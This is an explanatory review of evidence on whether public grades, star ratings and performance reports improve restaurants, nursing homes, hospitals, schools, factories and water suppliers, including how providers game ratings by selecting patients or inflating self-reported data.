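New York began grading restaurants in July 2010. Ho found no discernible reduction in foodborne illness, but he was writing only two years later, so the finding is an early one. He also found that disputes over grades were taking up time the city's inspectors could have spent on more dangerous restaurants. If so, grading could make food less safe even while it makes some kitchens cleaner.

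The King County trial is better evidence because the date each area switched to grades was chosen at random. It found no evidence of any health benefit. Handan-Nader and Ho report that it had an 85 per cent probability of detecting a 20 per cent fall in illness, but it could easily have missed a much smaller one.

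## Do providers improve when they are graded?

Restaurant owners in Los Angeles made repairs after the county started grading them, even if the grades prevented little illness. Nursing homes, hospitals and schools have responded similarly, usually by improving whatever the publisher measured. Some providers improved without pressure from customers, including hospitals that had lost no patients and English ambulance services, which patients cannot choose between.

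### Nursing homes after 2008

An extra star brought many nursing homes more residents. *Nursing Homes' Response to Composite Quality Ratings* (Perraillon and Konetzka, 2016) used the same regression discontinuity design to study how those homes responded. Compared with homes that had narrowly missed an extra star, homes that had narrowly gained one improved significantly at their next inspection, but their staffing and clinical scores did not change.

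The two researchers think the ratings led homes to put more effort into inspections, which count most towards the overall rating. That may be true, but it doesn't explain the difference at the cut-off, because the same formula applied on both sides. A manager who had just missed a star had at least as much reason to prepare for the next inspection as one who had just gained it. Perhaps the extra star helped by bringing in residents and money, or by giving staff a status they wanted to keep. Inspectors who knew the ratings may also have judged better-rated homes more leniently.

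The content and the publicity were the same for both groups of homes, so the improvement must come from the star or from something that came with it. But the finding comes from a conference abstract that doesn't give the size of the improvement. Perraillon's results on admissions changed a good deal between an early abstract and the published paper, so this finding is provisional.

Cheng (2025), in *Barriers to Choosing High-Quality Healthcare Providers*, used a measure that matters more to residents: deaths among people entering Californian nursing homes, adjusted for how ill they were. CMS introduced the stars everywhere at once, but they affected some homes more than others. Residents who were younger, better educated and less cognitively impaired already paid more attention to quality, and the stars tended to influence them most, so homes that drew on such residents had more to gain by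 improving. Cheng found that quality rose most in homes that drew on these residents and had been poor to begin with.

In Cheng's simulations, star ratings cut deaths by 3 per cent. Based on the paper's other figures, that is roughly two fewer deaths in the first 90 days for every 1,000 new residents. Most of the reduction came from homes improving, and little from residents choosing better homes.

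This is the best evidence that the stars made nursing homes safer, but it depends on a model of how homes and residents choose each other. Low-quality homes also became more selective about whom they admitted. If the adjustment for illness was incomplete, healthier residents could account for part of the fall in deaths. However, Cheng tested the quality measure using people's distance from different homes, and the results supported it.

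Cheng also simulated other policies. If discharge planners gave patients a shortlist of homes ranked by quality, the benefit would be five or six times that of the stars. Paying homes to hire more staff would have three or four times the benefit of the stars. The shortlist is also a simple summary, so the stars may fall short largely because too few people see them when choosing a home.

Interviews give some idea of what homes do to raise a rating. The US Department of Veterans Affairs runs 134 nursing homes and began publishing ratings for them in 2018. For *Quality Improvement Efforts in VA Community Living Centers Increased Following Public Reporting*, Davila, Mills and colleagues (2021) interviewed 12 staff at three of these homes, one each with a low, medium and high rating. All three had changed how they handled data, divided responsibilities and worked in teams. Staff said they wanted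 to give good care and to have a rating that reflected it.

Some of this could raise a rating without changing care, since a home that records its work more fully may look better. But staff at two of the homes also described tackling the weaknesses behind their low scores. The better-rated homes took more steps straight after learning their ratings, so the homes that least need to improve may respond fastest.

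### A public report, a private report and no report

In 2001 the Alliance, a group of employers around Madison, Wisconsin, that buys health care jointly, published a report called *QualityCounts* on 24 local hospitals. Judith Hibbard, from whom Bevan and Hamblin took their four conditions for effective reporting, saw a chance to test whether hospitals respond to publicity or just to learning how they have performed. *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2003) describes the experiment.

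*QualityCounts* gave each hospital up to five marks. A plus meant fewer deaths and complications than expected, a circle meant an average number and a minus meant more. One mark summarised surgery, another summarised all other care, and the rest covered hip and knee operations, heart care and maternity. The Alliance listed the best hospitals first and highlighted them with a band of colour. The report had no single grade, but readers could quickly see which hospitals had done well. It went out with the Madison newspaper, and employers sent it to their workers' homes.

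The researchers randomly assigned the state's other 98 general hospitals to receive either a private report on their own performance or no report. The 24 hospitals in the public report, *QualityCounts*, also received a detailed report, similar to the private one but with more information about how other hospitals had done. Hospitals in both the public and private groups therefore knew their own results, and the main difference was that the public group's results were also visible to their neighbours.

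Nine months later, the researchers asked hospitals what they were doing to improve maternity care, the area of care where results varied most. *Hospital Performance Reports* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2005) gives the results after two years.

| | Public report | Private report | No report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of maternity improvement activities, out of seven | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
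| Low-scoring hospitals trying to reduce bleeding after birth | 88% | 27% | 9% |
| Low-scoring hospitals still worse than expected after two years | 1 of 8 | two-thirds of 15 | almost two-thirds of 12 |

The most striking difference is in the middle row. Hospitals with private reports had been told as much about their own performance as those in the newspaper, but far fewer of them acted on bleeding after birth, which hospitals considered a major cause of the low maternity scores.

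Managers in the public group acted on the report even though they doubted its data. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated the data's validity 2.1 on average, compared with 2.6 in the private group, and managers from the lowest-scoring hospitals were the most critical. In the 2004 survey of nursing homes, by contrast, administrators' responses to a report card depended on whether they thought it was valid. The Wisconsin managers seem to have decided that a report they disliked still needed a response if it was widely read locally.

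The researchers did not choose the 24 public-report hospitals at random, which weakens the comparison. Before the report came out, only 5 per cent of them had scored better than expected on maternity, compared with 21 per cent in the private group and 26 per cent in the no-report group. These differences could be due to chance, but they left the public group more room to improve. The Alliance also bought care from all 24 hospitals, so managers may have worried about a large customer as well as their reputation. A later statewide campaign on bleeding after birth may instead have narrowed the gap between the groups by helping hospitals in all of them.

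The result also depends on one large regional hospital. When the researchers adjusted for hospital size and for how much the scores varied, the public group had improved no more than the private group, though both had improved more than hospitals with no report. The large hospital was the only one in the public group whose maternity rating had fallen. Without it, the public group had again improved more than the private group. It is hard to justify leaving out a hospital because of its result, particularly one that treats so many of the patients the report was meant to protect. The study is therefore good evidence that publicity makes hospitals try harder, but weaker evidence that it makes patients safer.

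### Reputation without lost patients

Hibbard and colleagues found no movement of patients away from low-rated hospitals or towards high-rated ones. They had records of 2,234 stays at 24 hospitals in the year before the report and the year after. That is about 47 stays per hospital per year, so a loss of 5 per cent would have meant two or three patients. The study could not have detected an effect as small as the one the nursing-home stars had on admissions, but it does rule out a large shift. Managers told the researchers that they expected the report to affect their hospitals' public image but not their market share.

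The managers had good reason to think so. More than 85 per cent of doctors in the area worked with only one hospital, so patients who wanted to change hospitals would usually have had to change doctors too.

The report did change what people thought. Before it came out, 40 per cent of those surveyed could correctly name a low-rated hospital. Among people who had come across the report, 63 per cent could do so shortly afterwards and 46 per cent two years later. Much of the effect had faded by then, but this group was still better informed than people who had never come across the report. Only 10 per cent of the group had used it to choose or recommend a hospital in those two years, while almost half had talked about it with someone.

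That talk can matter to a hospital even if no patients leave. Hospitals in the area raised an average of $250,000 a year from donations and had to recruit doctors and nurses who lived locally. They also expected another public report within two years, although the Alliance had not produced one by the end of the study.

The experiment does not show that the simple layout was necessary, because no hospital appeared in a report that was equally well publicised but hard to read. Hibbard and colleagues believe the layout was necessary because most public reports are too hard to interpret to damage anyone's reputation.

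### Waiting times and ambulances in England

In 2001 the government began giving English hospitals stars. Waiting times were among the targets that largely decided the rating, so a hospital where people waited too long for an operation could get no stars. A poor rating could put a chief executive's job at risk, but it was unlikely to drive away many patients, since most went where their family doctor sent them.

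Scotland had a health service very similar to England's but no star ratings and no comparable threat to managers. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, compared the two countries using difference-in-differences. The share of people on waiting lists who had already waited more than six, nine or twelve months fell in England relative to Scotland. Both published and unpublished figures showed this fall, though its size differed between them.

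In *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (2010), Propper and colleagues found no sign that hospitals had cut waiting times by neglecting the less closely monitored care that the study examined. Patients did not leave hospital in worse health either. Some hospitals did manipulate their waiting-time figures, which makes the true improvement harder to measure.

Ambulance response times followed a similar pattern. Bevan and Hamblin found that only England, where the eight-minute target counted towards star ratings, got ambulances to 75 per cent of the most urgent calls in time. People who dial 999 cannot choose their ambulance service, so competition for customers cannot explain the difference.

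Format, content, visibility and consequences all changed in England at once. Bevan and Hamblin emphasise the damage to reputations, while the phrase "targets and terror" puts more emphasis on the threat of dismissal. The comparison with Scotland can't show which mattered more, because Scottish managers faced neither. It also can't show whether a league table of waiting times, backed by the same threats, would have worked as well as the stars.

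### Schools that narrowly missed a better grade

In the autumn of 2007 New York City gave each school a grade from A to F, based on test results and other measures. The city rewarded schools for good grades and penalised them for bad ones, with closure a possible penalty. Rockoff and Turner (2010), in *Short-Run Impacts of Accountability on School Quality*, compared schools on either side of the grade cut-offs.

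The grades came out in November, and pupils sat their next English tests in January and their maths tests in March. Head teachers could hardly have replaced staff or redesigned courses by then. Yet pupils at schools that had narrowly received a low grade did better than pupils at schools that had narrowly avoided one, and the gain was larger in maths than in English. Parents also gave the low-graded schools better evaluations, which makes it less likely that the schools had only drilled pupils for the tests, although parents may have been reacting to visible effort.

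Here the worse grade prompted the improvement, whereas the nursing homes that improved were those with the extra star. The penalties may explain the difference. A school with an F could be closed, but CMS imposed no such penalty on a nursing home for having three stars instead of four. Rockoff and Turner's estimate combines the effects of the low grade and its penalties, so it does not separate the embarrassment of an F from the fear of closure.

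Florida used a different threat. If a school received two Fs within four years, its pupils could take public money to a private school or move to a better state school. In 2002 the state changed how it calculated grades, so some schools received an F they had not expected. In *Feeling the Florida Heat?*, Rouse, Hannaway and colleagues (2013) combined pupils' test results with surveys of the state's head teachers to find out how schools reacted.

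Schools under pressure spent more time on teaching, gave more attention to struggling pupils, reorganised the school day and gave teachers more resources. Test scores rose, and the researchers estimate that these changes could explain a significant part of the rise. This evidence is more informative than test scores alone because it shows that schools changed in ways that could plausibly help children learn. Because the formula had changed, schools were also reacting to a new grade rather than to a sudden fall in their own performance. As in New York, though, the grade came with a penalty.

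### Star ratings for factories

In June 2017 the pollution regulator in Maharashtra, India's most industrialised state, began rating factories from one star for the dirtiest to five for the cleanest. It was already measuring their chimney emissions, but IGC's *Star power* explains that the public could not easily make sense of the readings. Indian citizens had a legal right to request such data, though getting it took time and persistence. *Strengthening Environmental Regulations Through Transparency* (Sudarshan, Greenstone and colleagues, 2024) reports that factories knew their own results but not how they compared with others. The stars therefore changed the format and visibility of the data and also gave managers that comparison.

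Researchers persuaded the regulator to introduce the ratings as a randomised trial. According to EPIC-India's *Information Disclosure to Improve Environmental Regulation*, the state had just under 1,000 large factories in the industries covered, and a randomly chosen group joined the scheme first. The plan for the first phase, in AEA RCT Registry's *Clearing the Air* (2017), covered 198 factories. The regulator would publish the star ratings of 79, tell another 40 their ratings privately and leave the remaining 79 unrated.

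This design repeats the Wisconsin experiment but fixes its main weakness by choosing at random which factories face publicity. It also uses an actual star rating. However, it would not isolate the effect of the format, because no group of factories has its raw readings publicised in the same way.

No results have been published yet. J-PAL's *Increasing the Transparency of Environmental Regulation in India* describes a larger version of the trial, with 700 factories, about half of them publicised through a website, advertisements and press briefings, and lists the results as forthcoming. Sudarshan and colleagues reported in a 2024 brief that more than 400 factories had enrolled, but gave no effect on emissions. By then, two more Indian states, Odisha and Jharkhand, had launched their own star ratings.

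A weak effect would not be surprising. *Monitoring Industrial Pollution in India* (Sudarshan, 2023) reports that even the largest factories in Maharashtra averaged less than one pollution test a year between 2017 and 2020. A manager who cut pollution might therefore wait a long time for a better star rating, and a single unusual reading could decide it.

Evidence from an earlier Indian scheme is more encouraging. *Does Disclosure Reduce Pollution?* (2011) examines the Green Rating Project, which rated the country's largest pulp and paper mills. The dirtier mills cut their pollution significantly after the ratings, while the cleaner ones did not. This pattern would fit managers wanting to escape a bad rating, but it can also arise without ratings, because a very bad year is often followed by a more normal one.

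Sudarshan also describes a completed trial in Surat, a textile city in the neighbouring state of Gujarat. Factories had to install instruments that sent continuous readings from their chimneys to the regulator, in an order chosen at random. The trial involved no stars or publicity, but it gave the regulator far more detailed information than it had ever had. The regulator promised to contact the five worst polluters each week, starting with a text message. Those that stayed on the list would face a letter, a meeting, an inspection and, if they then failed a test, a legal notice.

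Average pollution fell from 338 to 185 milligrams per cubic metre during the study, but it also fell in factories without the instruments. At the end, readings were about 19 milligrams lower in factories with the instruments than in those without, with a margin of error of about 56. On a proportional scale, they were about 6 per cent higher. Both differences could easily be chance.

The regulator had sent the messages and letters and held the meetings. But factories with the new instruments were no more likely than the others to receive an inspection or a legal notice. The regulator's decisions about whom to prosecute were still influenced by the old manual tests and not by the continuous readings. Factory managers who noticed this had little reason to spend money running their filters, and nobody outside the regulator's office could see which factories were the worst polluters.

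## When have detailed reports worked without a grade?

Some detailed reports have had more effect than the chimney readings in Surat. American water suppliers broke fewer health standards after they began publishing annual reports, and fewer heart patients died after surgery once New York published hospitals' death rates. Neither scheme gave an overall grade. The evidence that publication caused the improvement is fairly good for water but much weaker for surgery, where some of the sickest patients may have been worse off.

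### Water reports for customers

In 1996 Congress required every community water supplier to produce an annual report stating where its water comes from, which contaminants it has found (even at legal levels) and which standards it has broken. WaterWorld's *Clinton Praises “Right to Know” Water Reports* quotes the president as predicting that suppliers with unsafe water would have "a crystal clear incentive to clean it up". The first reports came out in 1999 and covered 1998.

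The rules on delivery depend on the supplier's size.

| People served | How the supplier must provide the report |
|---|---|
| Up to 500 | On request |
| 501 to 9,999 | In a public place, such as a local newspaper |
| 10,000 to 99,999 | By post to customers |
| 100,000 or more | By post and online |

In *The impacts of the "right to know"* (2008), Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead used these thresholds to study 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Suppliers that had to mail their reports to customers cut total violations by 30 to 44 per cent. The more serious health violations fell by 40 to 57 per cent, according to the researchers' own summary (Bennear and Olmstead, *Information disclosure and drinking water quality*). Large suppliers had been committing about one violation every two years, so the drop in total violations is roughly one fewer per supplier every five to seven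 years.

The same two researchers later helped extend the work to the whole country. Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, followed 46,900 suppliers from 1990 to 2001. They matched each supplier above a size threshold with a similar one below it and used difference-in-differences to compare changes in their violations. Suppliers serving more than 500 people, which had to publish their reports, committed 0.039 fewer health violations a year, a fall of about 33 per cent. The fall began in the first year and lasted until the data ended. The researchers found no effect when they tested false, earlier start dates for the rule, which makes it less likely that violations in the two groups were already following different trends.

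However, part of this effect comes from violations rising among the small suppliers used for comparison, and the larger suppliers might not have got worse even without the rule. Before any statistical adjustment, violations fell by 0.023 a year among suppliers that had to publish and rose by about 0.016 among the small ones.

It is also unclear how much the method of delivery matters. Baker and colleagues found no consistent extra effect from mailing reports to customers or putting them online, so they conclude that disclosure itself mattered, not its form. But when they left out the 4,147 suppliers serving more than 10,000 people and fully controlled for size, the effect of publishing disappeared. Those were the suppliers that also had to mail their reports to customers, so a notice in the local newspaper may not have been enough.

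Fewer violations do not necessarily mean safer water. Earlier research found that some suppliers timed or chose their samples to avoid detecting a violation, and Baker and colleagues could not check for this nationally. Suppliers could also have reduced one kind of violation by risking another, because chlorine kills microbes but creates by-products that may cause cancer. Baker and colleagues looked for this trade-off and found no sign of it, but by-product violations were too rare for a very sensitive test.

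### Why the water suppliers responded

Customers could do little to punish a bad water supplier. Nearly all suppliers are local monopolies, and Baker and colleagues estimate that drinking accounts for only about 3 per cent of household water use, so switching to bottled water would hardly reduce a supplier's sales.

In earlier work, Bennear and Olmstead thought political pressure was the most likely explanation. Suppliers may have expected complaints once customers could read about violations. Bennear and Olmstead doubted that suppliers had learned anything from the reports, since suppliers already had to monitor their water and tell the state about violations.

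By 2023 they and Baker had come to favour learning as the explanation. The response did not clearly depend on a county's income, racial makeup or politics, which they took as evidence against political pressure. The response also lasted, as it would if suppliers had permanently changed their equipment or procedures.

The earlier explanation still seems at least as good. The smallest suppliers also had to compile a report, so they should have improved too if compiling it had taught suppliers how to avoid violations. Customers of the larger suppliers were more likely to see the report. A manager may also dread an angry public meeting whether the county is rich or poor.

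### Death rates for heart surgery

In December 1990 New York's health department began publishing each hospital's death rate for bypass surgery, in which surgeons route blood around a blocked artery in the heart. It added rates for individual surgeons in 1992. The department published raw rates and *risk-adjusted* rates, which account for how ill patients were before surgery. Without the adjustment, surgeons who took sicker patients would tend to look worse.

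Between 1989 and 1992 the risk-adjusted death rate fell 41 per cent, from 4.17 to 2.45 per cent, according to a study by Edward Hannan and others. Rates fell among the best, middling and worst performers. The review *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* counts the study among the most influential in the field.

Massachusetts published no such figures, but its death rate fell almost as fast. Ghali, Ash and colleagues, in *Statewide quality improvement initiatives and mortality after cardiac surgery*, found that risk-adjusted mortality there fell by 35 per cent between 1990 and 1992, and by 42 per cent by 1994. Surgery was getting safer in many places, so we cannot attribute all of New York's 41 per cent fall to its reports.

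Detailed reports may deserve some of the credit for the fall in deaths after bypass surgery in New York. California Healthline's *CARDIAC CARE* reports a study in which these deaths fell by 33 per cent among New York's Medicare patients and 19 per cent nationwide. This left New York's death rate about 17 per cent lower than if it had followed the national trend. *Provider profiling and quality improvement efforts in coronary artery bypass graft surgery* (Hannan, Vaughan Sarrazin and colleagues, 2003) compared five regions that had published results or run joint improvement programmes with the rest of the country from 1994 to 1999. New Jersey was the only one of the five to start its programme during those years, and the only one whose death rate fell significantly. The timing suggests that the programme helped, but the evidence comes from a single state.

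Surgeons can also improve by studying their results privately. *Cardiac surgery report cards*, a statistical critique, describes how teams in northern New England visited one another's hospitals to work out the best practice, and calls the approach highly effective. New York's programme may have worked partly this way. The University at Albany's *Cardiac Quality Improvement Initiative*, in its account of the state's heart registries, emphasises that hospitals and doctors used their own results to find where care could improve.

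The Healthcare Economist blog post *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) argues from two studies that report cards improve quality only when the public can see them. That claim is too strong if New England's results are sound, and in Wisconsin even private reports seem to have prompted a little extra effort.

### Patients who did not get an operation

A hospital can also lower its death rate by choosing its patients. Suppose it operates on 80 people with a 2 per cent risk of dying and 20 with a 12 per cent risk. On average, four of them die. If it turns away ten of the higher-risk patients and operates on ten more lower-risk ones instead, the average falls to three. That cuts the death rate by a quarter, even though the surgeons are no better.

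Risk adjustment should correct for this, but it can only use what is in the official data. The data may record that a patient has diabetes but not how severe it is, which the surgeon can see. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) cites a survey in which 63 per cent of heart surgeons said that because of the report cards they accepted only healthier candidates for bypass surgery, and 59 per cent of cardiologists, who refer patients to surgeons, said it had become harder to find a surgeon for the severely ill.

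Dranove and colleagues dealt with the problem by following older people who had had a heart attack, whether or not they then had surgery, because hospitals have little chance to pick patients in an emergency. They compared New York and Pennsylvania with the rest of the country from 1987 to 1994. Pennsylvania began publishing its own figures in late 1992. They treated a hospital stay in the year before the heart attack as a sign that a patient was sicker.

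The table shows the estimated effects of the reports within a year of the heart attack. In angioplasty, an alternative to bypass surgery, doctors widen the artery with a small balloon. Where there are two figures, one is for the assumption that New York's reports began to matter in 1991 and the other is for 1993.

| | Healthier patients | Sicker patients |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass surgery | Up 0.8 or 1.4 points | Almost no change |
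| Angioplasty | No clear change | Down 1.5 or 1.7 points |
| Return to hospital with heart failure | Down 0.2 points | Up about 2.1 points |
| Another heart attack | No clear change | Up about 0.4 points |
| Death | No clear change | No clear change, or up 0.8 points |

These are large effects for the sicker patients, since only 9.4 per cent of them would normally have returned with heart failure. Hospital spending on heart attack patients also rose by roughly 3 to 4 per cent. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the reports did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

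They then repeated the analysis using only patients who had bypass surgery, as earlier studies had done. This time, deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point. Much of the reports' apparent success could therefore come from healthier people having the operation.

Among sicker patients, returns to hospital with heart failure rose by more than angioplasties fell, so the drop in angioplasties can't fully explain the harm. Dranove and colleagues suggest that delays in treatment and other changes in care that they could not observe may also have contributed. When they compared the two states only with their neighbours, the effect on heart failure remained, but the rise in spending was no longer statistically significant.

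The study has other limits. Heart attack patients made up only about a quarter of older people having bypass surgery, and the data cover at most four years of reports. One clear benefit was that more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals, which may have been better equipped to treat them. Still, the study is a serious warning against judging a report's success by the numbers it publishes.

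### Nursing homes before the stars

Families barely responded to the clinical measures that CMS published for nursing homes from 2002, but some homes did. Pimentel and colleagues summarise research that found improvements in pain, residents' ability to walk, and the use of physical restraints and antipsychotic drugs. Homes that had started improvement work because of their scores made greater gains on some measures for short-stay patients.

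In the 2004 survey of administrators, 63 per cent of respondents had investigated their scores, 42 per cent had changed the priorities of their existing improvement work and 20 per cent had started something new. Homes with poor scores were more likely to act. However, fewer than half of the administrators approached responded, and those who did were probably more interested in the measures than those who did not.

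A few acknowledged less welcome responses. Nine per cent had moved staff from other work to the care that scored poorly, and 4 per cent had changed the kinds of patients they admitted. In a second survey in 2007, up to 80 per cent said they had made no major investment in response to the report cards. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from closer attention rather than new spending, though some may have come from better record-keeping.

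### Reports that changed little

Publishing safety data has not worked everywhere. In Cleveland, deaths fell no faster after hospitals' results became public than in the rest of the state, according to a study covered by the systematic review *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes*. Another Cleveland study found no link between a hospital being singled out as unusually good or bad and later changes in its death rate.

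Even a short, prominent report may go unnoticed. In the Chinese city of Qianjiang, ten clinics put up posters showing how often each doctor prescribed antibiotics and injections and how much the prescriptions cost. The posters also ranked the doctors on each measure. Ten months later, Chen, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 302 patients and found that only 22 per cent had read a poster (*Effects of public reporting of prescription indicators on patient choices*, 2023). Those who had read one understood the antibiotic and injection measures better than similar patients who hadn't, but were not reliably more likely to say they used the figures.

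Reviews of the wider research also find that providers respond more than users do. *Public release of hospital quality data for referral practices in Germany* summarises earlier work as showing that publication can change clinical practice but has little or no effect on patients' choice of provider. *Perceived barriers to effective implementation of public reporting of hospital performance data* reports that hospitals respond, but that the evidence on patients' health is uncertain and most of the research comes from the United States. Prang and colleagues suggest that studies have disagreed partly because the reporting schemes differed so much.

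### What the effective reports had in common

The water and surgery reports were easier to judge than most detailed reports. A water report can mention dozens of contaminants, but it has to point out any broken standard, and a broken standard is plainly bad. New York's surgery report centred on one outcome, death, which readers could compare across hospitals. Readers didn't have to weigh 19 measures against one another, as they did on the nursing-home website. This fits the evidence from college rankings and fund ratings, where people responded to information that showed which option was better. A detailed report can show that for each item without giving an overall grade.

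Managers also knew that the next report would come out a year later and that somebody with influence might read it. Water suppliers answered to state regulators as well as customers, and surgeons depended on cardiologists for patients. These features could explain the results, but nobody has tested them separately. Most patients in Qianjiang did not read the posters, even though the posters had only three measures, compared doctors directly, appeared every month and hung where patients would pass them.

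Detailed reports can also fail with expert readers. Surveys in Pennsylvania and New York in the 1990s found that most cardiologists knew about the surgery reports but were little influenced by them when deciding where to send patients. If New York's surgeons improved because of publication, they were probably reacting to their own results or to the threat to their reputations rather than to a loss of referrals.

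Journalists can make a detailed report matter to people who never read it. In 2003, Britain's professional society for heart surgeons published whether each surgeon met its standard. According to *Factors which influence the cardiac surgeon's decision not to operate on patients*, surgeons met the standard if their death rate fell within the 99.99 per cent confidence limits around the national average. Chance alone would push an average surgeon outside those limits only about once in 10,000 times, so almost everyone could expect to pass. The *Guardian* then used freedom of information law to obtain individual surgeons' death rates from hospitals, and printed them. Its figures mixed crude and adjusted rates, which made fair comparison difficult, but they showed differences that the society's simple verdict had hidden. By 2007 the health service regulator had become involved in publishing heart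 surgery results, according to *Professional autonomy and surveillance*.

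## How can a grade rise, or do harm, without safety improving?

Heart surgeons in New York could lower their published death rates by turning away the sickest patients. Providers with a summary grade can also look better by aiming for the nearest cut-off, neglecting whatever the grade leaves out or falsifying the data behind it. Even an accurate grade can do harm. England's schools inspectorate stopped giving one-word verdicts after a headteacher took her own life.

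### Effort near a cut-off

Suppose a care home needs an inspection score of c to get the higher of two grades. Its score is the sum of its existing quality q, any extra effort e and a random error, which follows a bell curve with standard deviation s. If the higher grade is worth V pounds a year to the home, then

gain from a little more effort = V × φ((c − q − e) / s) / s

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve (the normal density), which is 0.40 at the centre and 0.05 two standard deviations away. A little more effort raises the grade only if the home would otherwise have narrowly missed the higher one, and φ reflects how likely that is.

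The table uses a cut-off of 80, a standard deviation of 3 points and a grade worth £60,000.

| Score the home can expect | Gain per extra point |
|---|---|
| 70 | £30 |
| 74 | £1,100 |
| 78 | £6,400 |
| 80 | £8,000 |
| 82 | £6,400 |
| 86 | £1,100 |
| 90 | £30 |

If each extra point costs £5,000, a home expecting 78 has good reason to improve. Reaching 80 would cost £10,000 and raise its chance of the higher grade from 25 to 50 per cent, a gain worth about £15,000. A home expecting 70 would have to spend £50,000 to reach 80, for a benefit of £30,000, so the grade gives it no reason to try. A home expecting 90 could save £20,000 by letting its standards slip to 86, and would lose only about £1,300 through the slightly higher risk of missing the grade.

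More precise inspections would make the imbalance worse. Halving the random error would double the gain at the cut-off to £16,000 a point, but a home expecting 74 would then gain only about £5 a point.

Adding cut-offs helps because more homes are then close to one. A publisher can also print the exact score next to the grade, but this changes incentives only if people read the score. Morningstar printed each fund's percentile next to its globes, and most investors ignored it.

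The extra profit that goes with a higher grade also varies along the scale. Han, Yaraghi and Gopal (2016), in *Five-star ratings for sub-par service*, calculated the average daily profit per resident at Californian nursing homes between 2009 and 2013. It was $8.52 at one-star homes, $9.23 at two-star homes, $13.25 at four-star homes and $16.88 at five-star homes. For a home with 87 residents, the gap between four and five stars is about $115,000 a year, compared with $23,000 between one and two. The stars may not have caused these gaps, since better homes may attract richer residents anyway. But a manager who believed they did would see little financial reason to move from one star to two, which could be another reason why administrators of one-star homes cared less about their ratings.

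### Effort moves to what the grade measures

A home that works harder on a measured task may do less of something else. Economists call this the multitask problem.

Suppose staff have 100 hours a week to divide between preventing pressure sores, which counts towards the grade, and helping residents to eat, which does not. The benefit of each task to residents is the square root of the hours spent on it, so the first few hours do the most good. An even split gives the largest total benefit, √50 + √50 = 14.1. If the grade leads the manager to give pressure sores twice as much weight, she will assign 80 hours to preventing them and 20 to helping residents eat, and the total benefit will fall to √80 + √20 = 13.4. Residents will get 26 per cent more benefit from the graded task but 5 per cent less overall.

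The grade may also make staff work harder. If they put in about 11 per cent more hours, split in the same way, residents would be as well off as before, and any further effort would be a net gain. So the multitask argument shows how a grade could do harm, but we need evidence to tell whether it does. When English hospitals cut waiting times under the star ratings, Propper and colleagues looked for neglect of less closely monitored care and found none.

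If a testing body crashed cars only on the driver's side, a manufacturer could earn the top rating by strengthening that side alone, and the front passenger would be no safer. The testing body could prevent this by testing both sides, or by choosing the side at random once the car was on sale.

CMS has responded by adding measures to its nursing home ratings. The staffing rating now includes weekend staffing, which makes it harder for a home to earn stars with weekday hours alone. But each new measure reduces the weight of the others, and some important things, such as whether staff are kind, are hard to measure.

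### When a coarser grade reveals more

Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018) argue in *Coarse Grades* that if being rated is voluntary, the public may learn more from a coarse grade, such as "pass", than from an exact score, such as 73 out of 100. The coarse grade gives less detail about each product, but they argue that more providers will agree to be rated.

In their simplest example, firms' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, rescaled here to 0 to 100. Each firm knows its own quality, but buyers don't, so they value a product at the quality they expect it to have. Suppose applying for a rating costs a firm the value of 40 points of quality.

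If the publisher prints exact scores, a firm at 80 is left with 80 − 40 = 40 after paying for the rating. It would also get 40 without a rating, because buyers assume that an unrated firm is average for the range from 0 to 80. Only firms above 80 therefore apply, and buyers learn nothing about how the other 80 per cent differ.

If the publisher prints only "pass" for firms above 50, buyers value passing firms at 75 and the rest at 25. The gap of 50 is more than the cost of 40, so every firm above 50 applies. Buyers' typical error (the square root of the average squared error) falls from about 21 points to 14. A third scheme, which gives a plain pass to firms between 40 and 80 and prints exact scores above 80, cuts the error to about 10 points.

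These results depend on the cost of taking part. If the cost is 10 points, every firm above 20 applies for an exact score, and the typical error is under 3 points. With a pass-or-fail grade, the typical error would still be 14 points.

The researchers' count of environmental labels fits the theory. Of 174 voluntary labels in richer countries, only five gave exact scores or more than a few levels, while all five compulsory labels did. However, the people who run a voluntary scheme might also choose coarse grades to please the firms that use it.

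The model leaves out the problems described so far because Harbaugh and Rasmusen assume that a firm's quality is fixed and that the publisher measures it perfectly, so nobody can improve, slack or cheat. Their argument for coarse grades also doesn't apply to nursing homes or schools that have to be rated. It is more relevant to places such as Maricopa County, where restaurants can refuse a letter grade and many do. More of them might accept a plain pass, since none would have to display a C.

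### Changing the data instead of the care

The nursing-home stars gave managers an easy way to cheat, because the figures that homes supplied themselves could add up to two stars.

Han and colleagues studied 1,219 Californian homes. Between 2009 and 2013, the share with four or five stars rose from about 40 to 60 per cent for clinical quality and from 35 to 55 per cent overall. Staffing ratings also rose, while inspection ratings stayed flat. The flat inspection ratings are only weak evidence that the other ratings rose without real improvement, because inspection stars depend on a home's rank within its state and so cannot show general progress.

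The researchers also found that homes with more money to gain were more likely to add stars through their self-reported figures. This result, too, partly follows from how the rating works, since a home with five inspection stars has nothing to gain and cannot rise further, while a home with three has the most to gain and can add two.

Their comparison of star ratings with patients' complaints is more informative. Among homes with five stars overall, those with five inspection stars averaged 2.4 complaints, while those that had risen from three inspection stars averaged 4.1. Among homes with three inspection stars, those that rose to five overall did not have significantly fewer complaints than the others, so the extra stars seem to have given families little information about the care.

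Even this test has weaknesses. Complaints also feed into the inspection rating, so the two were bound to be related. The researchers counted complaints per home, and large homes will tend to have more. Homes with four inspection stars also don't fit the pattern, since those that gained a fifth had significantly fewer complaints.

To estimate how many homes were cheating, the researchers used a group they considered honest, whose stars had not risen and who had few complaints, to predict the highest rating each other home could plausibly reach. Of 3,033 yearly records from the other homes, 184 (6 per cent) were above the prediction. A looser test flagged 12.5 per cent. In *Nursing Homes Gaming System to Improve Medicare Star Ratings*, a university news article from 2018, Hellegaard reports this as "at least 6 percent of the nursing homes". But the 6 per cent is a share of yearly records, and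 it leaves out the group considered honest. The share of all records is about 4 per cent.

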